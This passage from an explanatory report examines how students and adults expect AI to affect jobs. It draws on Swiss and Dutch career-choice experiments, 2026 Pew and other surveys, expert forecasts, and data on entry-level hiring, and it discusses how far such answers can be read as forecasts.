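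Adults would give up even more pay to reduce their automation risk. In a similar experiment with almost 6,000 people, Cattaneo, Gschwendt and Wolter (2024), in *How Scary Is the Risk of Automation?*, found that respondents would give up almost 20% of the median wage for a risk 10 points lower. For a 20-point difference, Gschwendt and colleagues put the figure at 34% for adults, compared with 12.2% for adolescents. This comparison is loose because the two experiments offered different features, but Cattaneo and colleagues also found that younger adults would give up less than older ones.

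These amounts depend on the options teenagers are given. The salaries in the Swiss experiment differed by at most 1,000 francs, because larger differences had outweighed everything else in a pilot study. Teenagers who would in principle give up 853 francs to avoid risk may therefore ignore risk when one job pays much more. Gschwendt and colleagues say they did not aim to predict career choices.

The experiment also gave participants a risk percentage for each occupation. Outside it, 15-year-olds have to get their estimates elsewhere, and most probably rely on the news, their parents or trying a chatbot themselves. If headlines convince a student that office work has become 20 points riskier, the Swiss results imply that it would have to pay about 12% more to remain as attractive. The student may be reacting consistently to an estimate that is wrong.

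### Giving Dutch students job-market facts

de Koning, Dur and Fouarge (2026), in *Correcting Beliefs about Job Opportunities and Wages*, tested what happens when students receive a forecast directly. They worked with 28,186 Dutch students aged 13 to 16 in 243 schools that prepare students for vocational education. The students were already using an online career program, which asked them 90 questions and suggested 20 occupations out of 353. Each student picked five of these, ranked them and estimated the job opportunities and hourly pay in each.

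The researchers then divided the schools at random. Students in some schools saw a six-year forecast of job opportunities for their five occupations, made by a research center at Maastricht University. Others saw the forecast along with typical wages, and the rest saw neither. After a short video about work in general, all the students estimated and ranked again.

Students' original estimates were poor. They overrated both job opportunities and pay, most of all for their favorite occupation. When two of a student's five occupations had different forecasts, the student ranked them correctly 30% of the time, ranked them incorrectly 26% of the time, and rated them equal 44% of the time. So when students did see a difference, they were right only about 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

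Students who saw the information gave estimates much closer to the forecast, mainly because they corrected their overestimates. The information changed their preferences less, with up to 7.9% switching their favorite occupation, compared with 5.7% of students who did not see it. Those who switched tended to choose an occupation with better prospects.

Education records for about half of the eligible students show that the effect lasted. Students who had seen the information entered programs with up to 2.4% better job opportunities and up to 1.4% higher pay. Among those who had graduated by 2025, the advantage was up to 3.1% in job opportunities and about 1% in pay, though the pay difference could be due to chance. On the five-step scale from "very poor" to "very good", the improvement at entry was less than a tenth of a step. Most students who changed direction stayed within the same sector.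 Still, students had spent only 14 to 24 extra seconds on the information, and providing it cost the researchers about two euros per student.

In these records, 28% of the students who entered vocational education chose a program linked to any of the five occupations they had picked, and about 15% chose one linked to their favorite. Some had picked their occupations only a year or two earlier.

"Better" here means better according to the Maastricht forecast, which was both the information students received and the standard used to judge their choices. The experiment shows that teenagers' expectations move toward a forecast from a credible institution, and that some of them then act on it. It did not test whether the forecast came true. If a pollster had surveyed these students the next day, their answers would have looked better informed, but only because they had been given the forecast.

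### Students who said AI had not changed their plans

Some teenagers say that AI has not affected their choices. In *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?*, Alpizar-Chacon, Keuning and colleagues (2025) surveyed 410 Dutch computing students at high schools, colleges and universities, and asked the high school students whether the rise of generative AI had changed their decision about studying computer science or a related subject. Of the 80 who answered, 79% said it had not, 11% said it had influenced them positively and 10% negatively.

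That is some evidence against a large shock, but these students are unusual. All of them had already chosen computing as an elective, so the sample leaves out any student AI had put off the subject before then. They came from only seven schools, and more of them described their teachers as positive about AI than as negative. With 80 answers, the true share of such students who felt no influence could plausibly be between 70% and 88%.

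Even so, 22 of the same students (27.5%) had once considered studying computing but no longer did. Only eight students said AI had influenced them negatively, so at least 14 of the 22 had dropped the idea without blaming AI. Attributing all 22 changes of mind to AI would have exaggerated its effect nearly threefold in this group.

The Dutch and Swiss results are compatible. A minority of students changing their behavior could produce the 8% fall in Swiss searches, and 21% of the Dutch students reported some influence. The Dutch influences nearly canceled out, while Swiss searches fell overall. In Switzerland, answers to general questions also suggest less concern about AI than behavior does. In a 2024 survey described by Swissinfo, only a quarter of respondents expected AI to reduce their opportunities, although the popularity of commercial apprenticeships had just fallen clearly for the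 first time in six years. A political scientist at the polling institute called the link between that fall and AI "still speculative".

### Why a shift in plans can be an echo of the news

Swiss students did not anticipate the launch of ChatGPT. Their searches did not change in the weeks before it and fell within weeks afterward. Surveys of these students in October 2022 and January 2023 would have correctly shown that they had turned against office work. But the timing of that shift would have reflected only ChatGPT's release date, which was already widely known.

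News can also affect young people's choices even when it isn't about jobs. A gold medal gives students no information about how many workers an occupation will need, yet it affected searches about as much as ChatGPT did. De Koning and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Conlon, who found that students were more likely to enroll in a program they had received information about, regardless of what the information was. Adults respond to information too. In a survey experiment by Lergetporer and his colleagues, telling workers how easily machines could do their occupation's work raised willingness to retrain by five percentage points among those in highly automatable jobs.

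A formula shows how little a larger survey helps when everyone has heard the same news. Suppose each teenager's forecast for an occupation contains a shared error, from that news, and a private error, from the teenager's own misjudgment. If the shared error has variance s² and the private errors have variance p² and are independent, the average forecast of n teenagers has an error with variance

s² + p²/n

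If the typical shared error is 10 percentage points and the typical private error is 30, one teenager will be off by about 32 points and the average of 100 teenagers by about 10.4. Averaging 10,000 teenagers would reduce the error only to 10.0.

The formula probably makes Swiss teenagers look too passive. ChatGPT was free to try, so a student could ask it to write a business letter and draw conclusions about office work from the result. That would be first-hand evidence about the technology, but thousands of students running the same test would also share any errors it led to. The quality of a chatbot's letters also doesn't show how many clerks firms will want.

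### How a fast reaction could still be right

The students reacted quickly, but they may still have been right. The best evidence for this is that the occupations they turned away from were those that experts later rated as most exposed to AI and language models. According to the published version of the Goller study, these ratings did not exist when the students made their searches, so the students can't have copied them. But the students and the experts may have drawn the same conclusion from the same chatbot.

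Swiss hiring has since moved in the same direction as the students' searches, so giving up on an office apprenticeship in December 2022 now looks sensible. *KOF Studie KI Schweizer Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a study from the economic research institute KOF, found that after the arrival of generative AI, the number of unemployed job seekers rose by up to 27% more in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones, while job advertisements fell more in the highly exposed occupations. Reuters' *Fewer job offers for junior roles due to AI, Swiss study shows* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 7.3 million Swiss job advertisements, in which the share for entry-level roles was 32% lower in 2025 than the average for 2019 to 2022. Marketing, administration, finance and IT were among the fields hit hardest.

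Employers' plans shift in the same direction. In *Automation in the Wake of GenAI*, Gschwendt and Schilter (2026) presented recruiters at over 2,800 Swiss firms with scenarios in which technology took over some of an occupation's tasks. The recruiters planned to cut training places, and planned larger cuts when they expected technology to take over more tasks. Less than a third of the average reduction was in places for specialists whom firms would still have needed. The rest reflected lower demand for the occupation itself.

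None of these findings shows that AI caused the decline. Interest rates, the end of the pandemic hiring boom and other changes may have affected office work at the same time. *AI and jobs*, a blog post, makes this objection to a well-known Stanford paper, which found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations fell 16% after ChatGPT appeared. The post argues that the decline began earlier. In the European Union, vocational occupations' share of online job vacancies fell until mid-2022, then rose from below 33% to above 36% by early 2025, according to Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training. Cedefop notes that a recovery in construction and manufacturing could explain some of this rise.

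A forecaster could find out whether the students knew something by comparing occupations in an equation such as

J = a + b·S + c·V + d·E

Here J is the change in an occupation's jobs over the years after 2022, and S is the change in students' searches just after the launch. V is the change in job advertisements up to that point, and E is how exposed newspapers and experts said the occupation was at the time. If b is close to zero, the searches added little to what the advertisements and the news already showed. If b is clearly positive, students who turned away from an occupation had seen a decline that didn't show up in the other sources. The estimate of b would depend mostly on occupations where students and experts disagreed, because b can't be measured where everyone gave the same answer.

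Apprentices who started in the summer of 2023 finished their training in 2026 or will finish in 2027, so researchers can now compare their jobs and pay with those of earlier graduates in the same occupations. They will have to account for the weaker applicants who took commercial apprenticeships after the launch. If those apprentices struggle to find work, the reason may be their own abilities rather than AI doing the job. The students who avoided these apprenticeships would then seem to have predicted the poor job prospects correctly, even though their absence helped cause them.

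## What surveys on AI and jobs say in 2026, and how far they can be read as forecasts

The Swiss researchers had to infer teenagers' views on AI from their searches, whereas pollsters ask people directly. In 2026, pollsters surveyed groups ranging from American seventh graders to young mathematicians. Most people who answered a question about jobs in general expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. These answers are harder to check than the career expectations of earlier cohorts.

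### What Americans told Pew

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,488 adults that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, conducted from June 22 to 28, 2026. In the survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% when Pew asked the same question in August 2024. In both years, only 5% expected more jobs.

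Pew also asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people feel more concerned or more excited.

| Age | Expected fewer jobs, 2024 | Expected fewer jobs, 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2024 | More concerned than excited, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | 39% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | 47% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | 56% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | 59% | 59% |

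The 12-point rise among people under 30 is probably real. Pew Research Center (2026) reports a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points for the whole 2026 sample, and the margin is wider for a single age group. But even if it were 6 points for the under-30s in both years, chance alone would rarely produce a rise this large.

Young adults were less pessimistic than people aged 30 to 64 in 2024, but the two groups now hold about the same view. These figures give no evidence that young adults know something about the job market that the older group doesn't.

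Concern about AI is a feeling and shouldn't be treated as a forecast about jobs. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI fell by 9 percentage points in two years, while the share expecting fewer jobs rose by 3 points.

Pew also found that, across 37 countries, more people expected AI to cut jobs than to add them, especially in richer countries (Search Engine Journal, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*, 2026). Americans were the third most pessimistic, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026).

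General optimism about AI also varies with national income. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) uses a 2025 survey in which 74% of Nigerians but only 35% of Americans thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks. Across 37 countries, people were less optimistic where senior professionals earned more (correlation of −0.44). People in rich countries may be right to worry more, since those countries have more office work for AI to take over, or they may just have read more alarming news.

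A European Commission survey of 18 member states in the spring of 2026 found that younger, lower-income and less-educated people were the most afraid of losing work to AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI*. However, Steele and Cruz compared several sets of AI exposure ratings and found that those published since 2020 are higher for better-paid jobs. The less-educated respondents could still be right to be more afraid, because exposure ratings don't show who will lose a job or how hard it will be for them to find another.

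### Students who say AI changed their plans

In an August 2026 CNBC and SurveyMonkey poll about AI, 31% of the college students polled said they had changed their career plans because of AI, 39% had considered switching majors, and 24% had changed the jobs or companies they were applying to. *Nearly 1 in 3 College Students Are Changing Careers Over AI* (Stillman, 2026) reports these figures but does not give the number of students polled. It also cites an April report by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, an education nonprofit, which found that about 42% of students working toward a bachelor's degree and 56% of those working toward a two-year degree had given at least "a fair amount" of thought to changing majors because of AI.

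Students know much more about their own plans than about the economy, so these answers deserve some trust. But students may be wrong about why their plans changed. College students often change their plans, and someone who would have left computer science anyway may blame AI because others do. Most of the Dutch students who had dropped the idea of studying computing did not blame AI.

Even if all 31% changed plans because of AI, the effect on the mix of careers could be small. If they all moved to a different field and everyone else stayed put, the share error between the old mix of plans and the new one could be anywhere from 0 to 0.31, depending on how many of the moves canceled out. Enrollment records can show which end of that range is closer to the truth, but the poll can't. Computer science, one of the fields that career coaches say makes students most nervous, lost about 8% of its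 undergraduates in the year to fall 2025.

Britebound's *Teens and the AI Future* (2026) draws on a survey of 3,000 American students in grades 7 to 12. More than four in five used AI tools, but relatively few felt confident they had the AI skills they would need at work. This finding is not a forecast, because a student can feel unprepared for an AI-related job without having any view on how many jobs there will be.

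Britebound also has a stake in the result because it runs career programs for students. The report recommends more investment in AI teaching and "career-connected learning". That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it gives Britebound a reason to ask whether students feel unprepared. CNBC, SurveyMonkey and Pew have no similar student services to promote.

Young mathematicians have much closer experience of the technology. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months. Nearly all of them answered before October 6, when OpenAI published hundreds of results produced by its AI, so the survey does not capture their reaction.

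The mathematicians were judging their own careers in a field they know well, which makes this one of the more informative surveys of the year. But they reported only the direction in which their chance of staying had changed, so a fall from 60% to 55% counts the same as a fall from 60% to 5%. The answers also don't distinguish leaving because universities have no post to offer from leaving because the work no longer appeals. Researchers could check the forecast in a few years by comparing the share of this group who stayed with the share from earlier classes.

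### Why 73% agreement is not a 73% chance

Pew asked whether, over the next 20 years, AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference. Respondents could also say they weren't sure. The answers don't show how likely people think each outcome is. If everyone saw a 55% chance of fewer jobs, 100% of respondents would choose "fewer jobs". If everyone saw a 45% chance of fewer jobs and a 55% chance of little difference, nobody would. A 10-point change in belief could therefore move the result from 0% to 100%.

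Manski's reasoning about yes-or-no answers implies that the 71% figure reveals little about the average probability people give to "fewer jobs". With three outcomes to choose from, a person can consider "fewer jobs" the most likely while giving it a probability just above one-third. If all of the 71% gave it that probability and everyone else gave it zero, the average would be about 24%. If the 71% were certain of it and everyone else gave it one-half, the average would be about 86%.

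The rise among young adults could also come from a fairly small change in belief. Suppose people answer "fewer jobs" when they think the chance of that is above 50%, and their estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. The share giving that answer would then rise from 61% to 73% if the average estimate rose by 6 or 7 points, from about 56% to about 62%. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the average would have moved only from 53% to 56%.

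A checkable forecast needs a quantity, a date and a probability. Pew's question has no quantity, since a loss of 10,000 jobs and a loss of 50 million both count as "fewer". It also doesn't specify whether "fewer" means fewer than today or fewer than there would have been without AI. If the country has 160 million jobs today and 170 million in 2046, but would have had 180 million without AI, then AI would have led to fewer jobs even though the total grew.

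The question covers the 20 years after each survey, so the deadline moves later each time it is asked. Answers from 2024 can be checked in 2044 and those from 2026 in 2046.

Other forecasts include more of the three things needed, which are a quantity, a date and a probability. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. He gave a quantity and a date but no probability. Volunteer forecasters on the public website Metaculus give all three in its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*. Their median forecast for overall employment in the United States is a rise of 1% by 2027, followed by falls of 0.5% by 2030 and 4% by 2035. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public for the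 same kind of forecast on several measures of the economy.

| Source | Quantity | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew's 2026 question | "fewer jobs" | within 20 years | none |
| Survey of young mathematicians | a lower chance of staying | none | direction of change only |
| Amodei | unemployment of 10–20% | within five years | none |
| Metaculus | 0.5% fall in employment | 2030 | median |
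| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | labor force participation of 61.0% | start of 2030 | median, with a range |

### The public and the experts

In 2024, Pew asked AI experts as well as the public its question about jobs. The experts were 1,013 people in the United States who had presented or published at one or more of 21 AI conferences, according to a CNET article, *Americans see lots of reasons to worry about AI, Pew survey finds*. Of the experts, 39% expected fewer jobs over 20 years, compared with 64% of the public, and 19% expected more jobs, compared with 5% of the public. A third of the experts thought AI would not make much difference.

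The two groups also judged individual occupations, as described in Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years* (2025).

| Occupation | Public expecting fewer jobs | AI experts expecting fewer jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 73% | 73% |
| Journalists | 59% | 60% |
| Teachers | 43% | 31% |
| Truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| Lawyers | 23% | 38% |

The public was more pessimistic than the experts about jobs overall but much less pessimistic about truck drivers and lawyers. The experts may know more about how well driverless trucks work. But employment also depends on whether freight companies buy the trucks and regulators allow them, and writing a conference paper on AI does not give someone expertise in those questions. The makeup of the expert panel also matters, because 63% of the men on it and 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country.

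When Karger and colleagues asked for numerical forecasts, the public was more optimistic than the economists. Their survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. One of the main questions was about labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which stood at 62.6% in January 2025. The median economist expected 61.0% at the start of 2030 and 58.3% in 2050, while the median member of the public expected 62.0% and 60.0%.

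The comparison with Pew is loose. Labor force participation is not a count of jobs, and it is likely to fall anyway as the population ages. Pew's experts worked on AI, while Karger's were economists. Karger's public respondents were also paid volunteers who received background information and historical data and spent an average of eight hours on the survey. Still, many people who would choose "fewer jobs" from a list would probably give a number close to today's if asked for one. The public's median forecast for 2030 equaled the actual rate in February 2026, so it is effectively a persistence baseline.

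The economists' own answers show that "fewer jobs" can mean a small effect. The median economist expected labor force participation of 61.5% in 2030 if AI progressed slowly, and 61.0% when allowing for every possibility. The half-point difference is a rough estimate of the effect of faster AI, and equals about 1.35 million people among about 270 million adults. An economist who held this view could reasonably choose either "fewer jobs" or "not much difference" in Pew's survey.

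There is considerable uncertainty around the economists' median. When Karger and colleagues combined all the economists' answers into one distribution, 80% of it put labor force participation in 2030 between 56.9% and 65.2%. That range includes a clear rise, but also a larger and longer-lasting drop than the one in the pandemic, when participation fell from 63.3% to 60.1% in two months.

Much of the public's pessimism about jobs doesn't seem to come from expecting more AI use than experts do. On another forecasting panel, experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The experts' median forecast was 2% growth in white-collar employment by 2030.

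Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how capable it would become. Knowing a lot about AI is therefore not enough to predict its economic effects. The economists expected clerks, machine operators and assemblers to lose jobs and care and health workers to gain them. Their predictions about which occupations would grow were not visibly related to a well-known rating of AI exposure.

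These forecasts may already be out of date, because the economists made them before most of the AI models of 2026 came out. On average, they gave only a 14% chance to a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Under that scenario, they expected labor force participation of 59.3% in 2030 and an unemployment rate of 6%, which is still well below the figures Amodei mentioned.

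Anyone will be able to score the forecasts. If labor force participation is 61.2% at the start of 2030, the economists' median forecast will have been off by 0.2 percentage points and the public's by 0.8. Such comparisons are one purpose of the study, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary for general readers.

### Older polls on automation

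An earlier Pew survey on automation questioned technology experts instead of the public, and the date it asked about has now passed. In *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014), Smith and Anderson asked 1,896 experts whether AI and robots would have displaced more jobs than they created by 2025. The experts split almost evenly, with 48% saying yes and 52% saying no.

American employers had roughly 20 million more people on their payrolls in 2025 than in 2014, so "no" looks like the better answer, at least for the United States. That isn't certain, because population growth and a long economic recovery could have added more jobs than machines removed. The 48% is not a probability, but if we treat it as one and accept "no" as the outcome, its Brier score is 0.48², or about 0.23, barely better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

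In *Public Predictions for the Future of Workforce Automation* (2016), Smith reported that 65% of about 2,000 American adults surveyed in 2015 expected that within 50 years robots and computers would do much of the work that people do. But 80% of the workers among them expected their own job to exist in its current form in 50 years. These answers are hard to reconcile, but people may judge the economy by what they hear and their own job by what they see at work.

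Nobody can check these answers until 2065. They also can't be treated as earlier answers to Pew's current question, which covers 20 years and asks about the number of jobs rather than who does the work. If pollsters had asked in 2015 what a particular occupation would look like five years later, several rounds of results would now be available.

### What has happened to young workers so far

One poll suggests that AI has displaced few workers. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports a nationally representative survey of 1,250 employed adults, in which about 3% had lost a job to AI between 2023 and 2026, 6% had moved into a role that AI created, and 9% had gained a promotion connected with AI.

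The survey covered only employed people, so it probably understates job losses to AI. It left out anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another, as well as graduates who had never found a first job. The workers also may not have known why they lost a job or won a promotion. An employer may cite AI when it is cutting costs for other reasons, or cite costs when it is buying AI.

Payroll records avoid some of these problems. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used them in their Stanford paper on young Americans in AI-exposed occupations. The estimated fall in these workers' employment, relative to other workers, was 13% in one version of the paper and 16% in another. Employment of older workers in the same occupations changed little.

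Karger and colleagues note that pay in the exposed occupations rose while employment of young people fell. Rising pay can mean that workers are scarce, as it may have for the teamsters. Here it could instead mean that firms were using fewer, more experienced workers, since average pay rises when the lowest-paid beginners are no longer counted.

Several other studies cast doubt on AI as the cause. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in employment among young workers, but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing beginners, employment among them should have fallen most at the firms using it. Gimbel and colleagues found that the overall mix of occupations stayed fairly stable.

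Remote work is a rival explanation to AI for the fall in entry-level employment. It makes beginners more expensive to train, and it became common slightly before generative AI did. Steele and Cruz describe a study by Lambert and Schindler of job postings and new hires in four English-speaking countries from 2017 to 2025, in which remote work explained the fall better than AI did. But the jobs that people can do from home are largely the jobs that AI can help with (the correlation was 0.7), so it will be hard to separate the two explanations statistically.

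Firms that buy AI may even be hiring more. Steele and Cruz also discuss a study of nearly 22,000 firms by Ramp, a financial services company, and Revelio Labs, which analyzes workforce data. The firms that spent the most on AI, an average of $33 per employee per month, increased their staff by 10.2% over the following two years, mostly in entry-level roles. Steele and Cruz doubt that such modest spending caused so much growth. Firms that were already expanding may have bought more software of every kind.

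The largest estimate of missing jobs comes from a November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market. According to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs*, the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so the other 800,000 are jobs expected under that trend that employers never added. The rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs over the same period.

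The report attributes the gap to weak hiring instead of layoffs and names AI as a possible cause. The size of the gap depends on the assumption that white-collar work would have kept growing as it did before 2020. Projections from past trends can be badly wrong, as one would have been for loan officers. The fall of 700,000 does not depend on any assumed trend, and it makes the 2% growth that the forecasting panel expects by 2030 look harder to reach.

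### What young job seekers can see first

If employers respond to AI by hiring less, job applicants will notice before national employment figures change much. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers, and each year 100 leave and employers hire 100 replacements. If employers cut hiring by 30%, they hire 70 people, and the occupation ends the year with 970 workers. Employment has fallen by only 3%, which could happen in an ordinary bad year, but applicants face 30% fewer openings.

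Unemployment figures and layoff counts can also miss the change. A graduate who wanted an office job but works in a café counts as employed, and one who goes back to college and stops looking for work is outside the labor force.

Young people who told Pew that AI would cut jobs may have been drawing on first-hand experience. Stan cites a Harvard study that found startups built around AI hire fewer junior staff and more experienced ones, which a 23-year-old applying to such firms might well notice. Workers can similarly sense when their own employer is in trouble, but an applicant may deal with dozens of employers in a few months.

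People can learn only a limited amount about AI's effect on jobs by applying for work. An applicant who receives no reply can't tell whether the employer is using AI, saving money or refusing to train beginners remotely. Replies may also become rarer because AI tools let everyone send more applications, even if employers hire as many people as before. Applicants also learn only about this year's hiring, while Pew asked about the next 20 years.

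Pollsters could collect this knowledge without mentioning AI. They could ask recent job seekers which occupation they applied to, how many applications they sent in the past three months, and how many interviews and offers they received. If pollsters repeated these questions every quarter, a fall in offers per applicant in one occupation might serve as an early warning, which they could later check against payroll records.

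To test whether young adults' pessimism comes from looking for work, Pew could also compare under-30s who had applied for a job in the past year with those who hadn't. If the share expecting fewer jobs rose mainly among applicants, the 12-point rise would probably reflect hiring conditions to some extent. If it rose equally in both groups, the news would be the more likely source.
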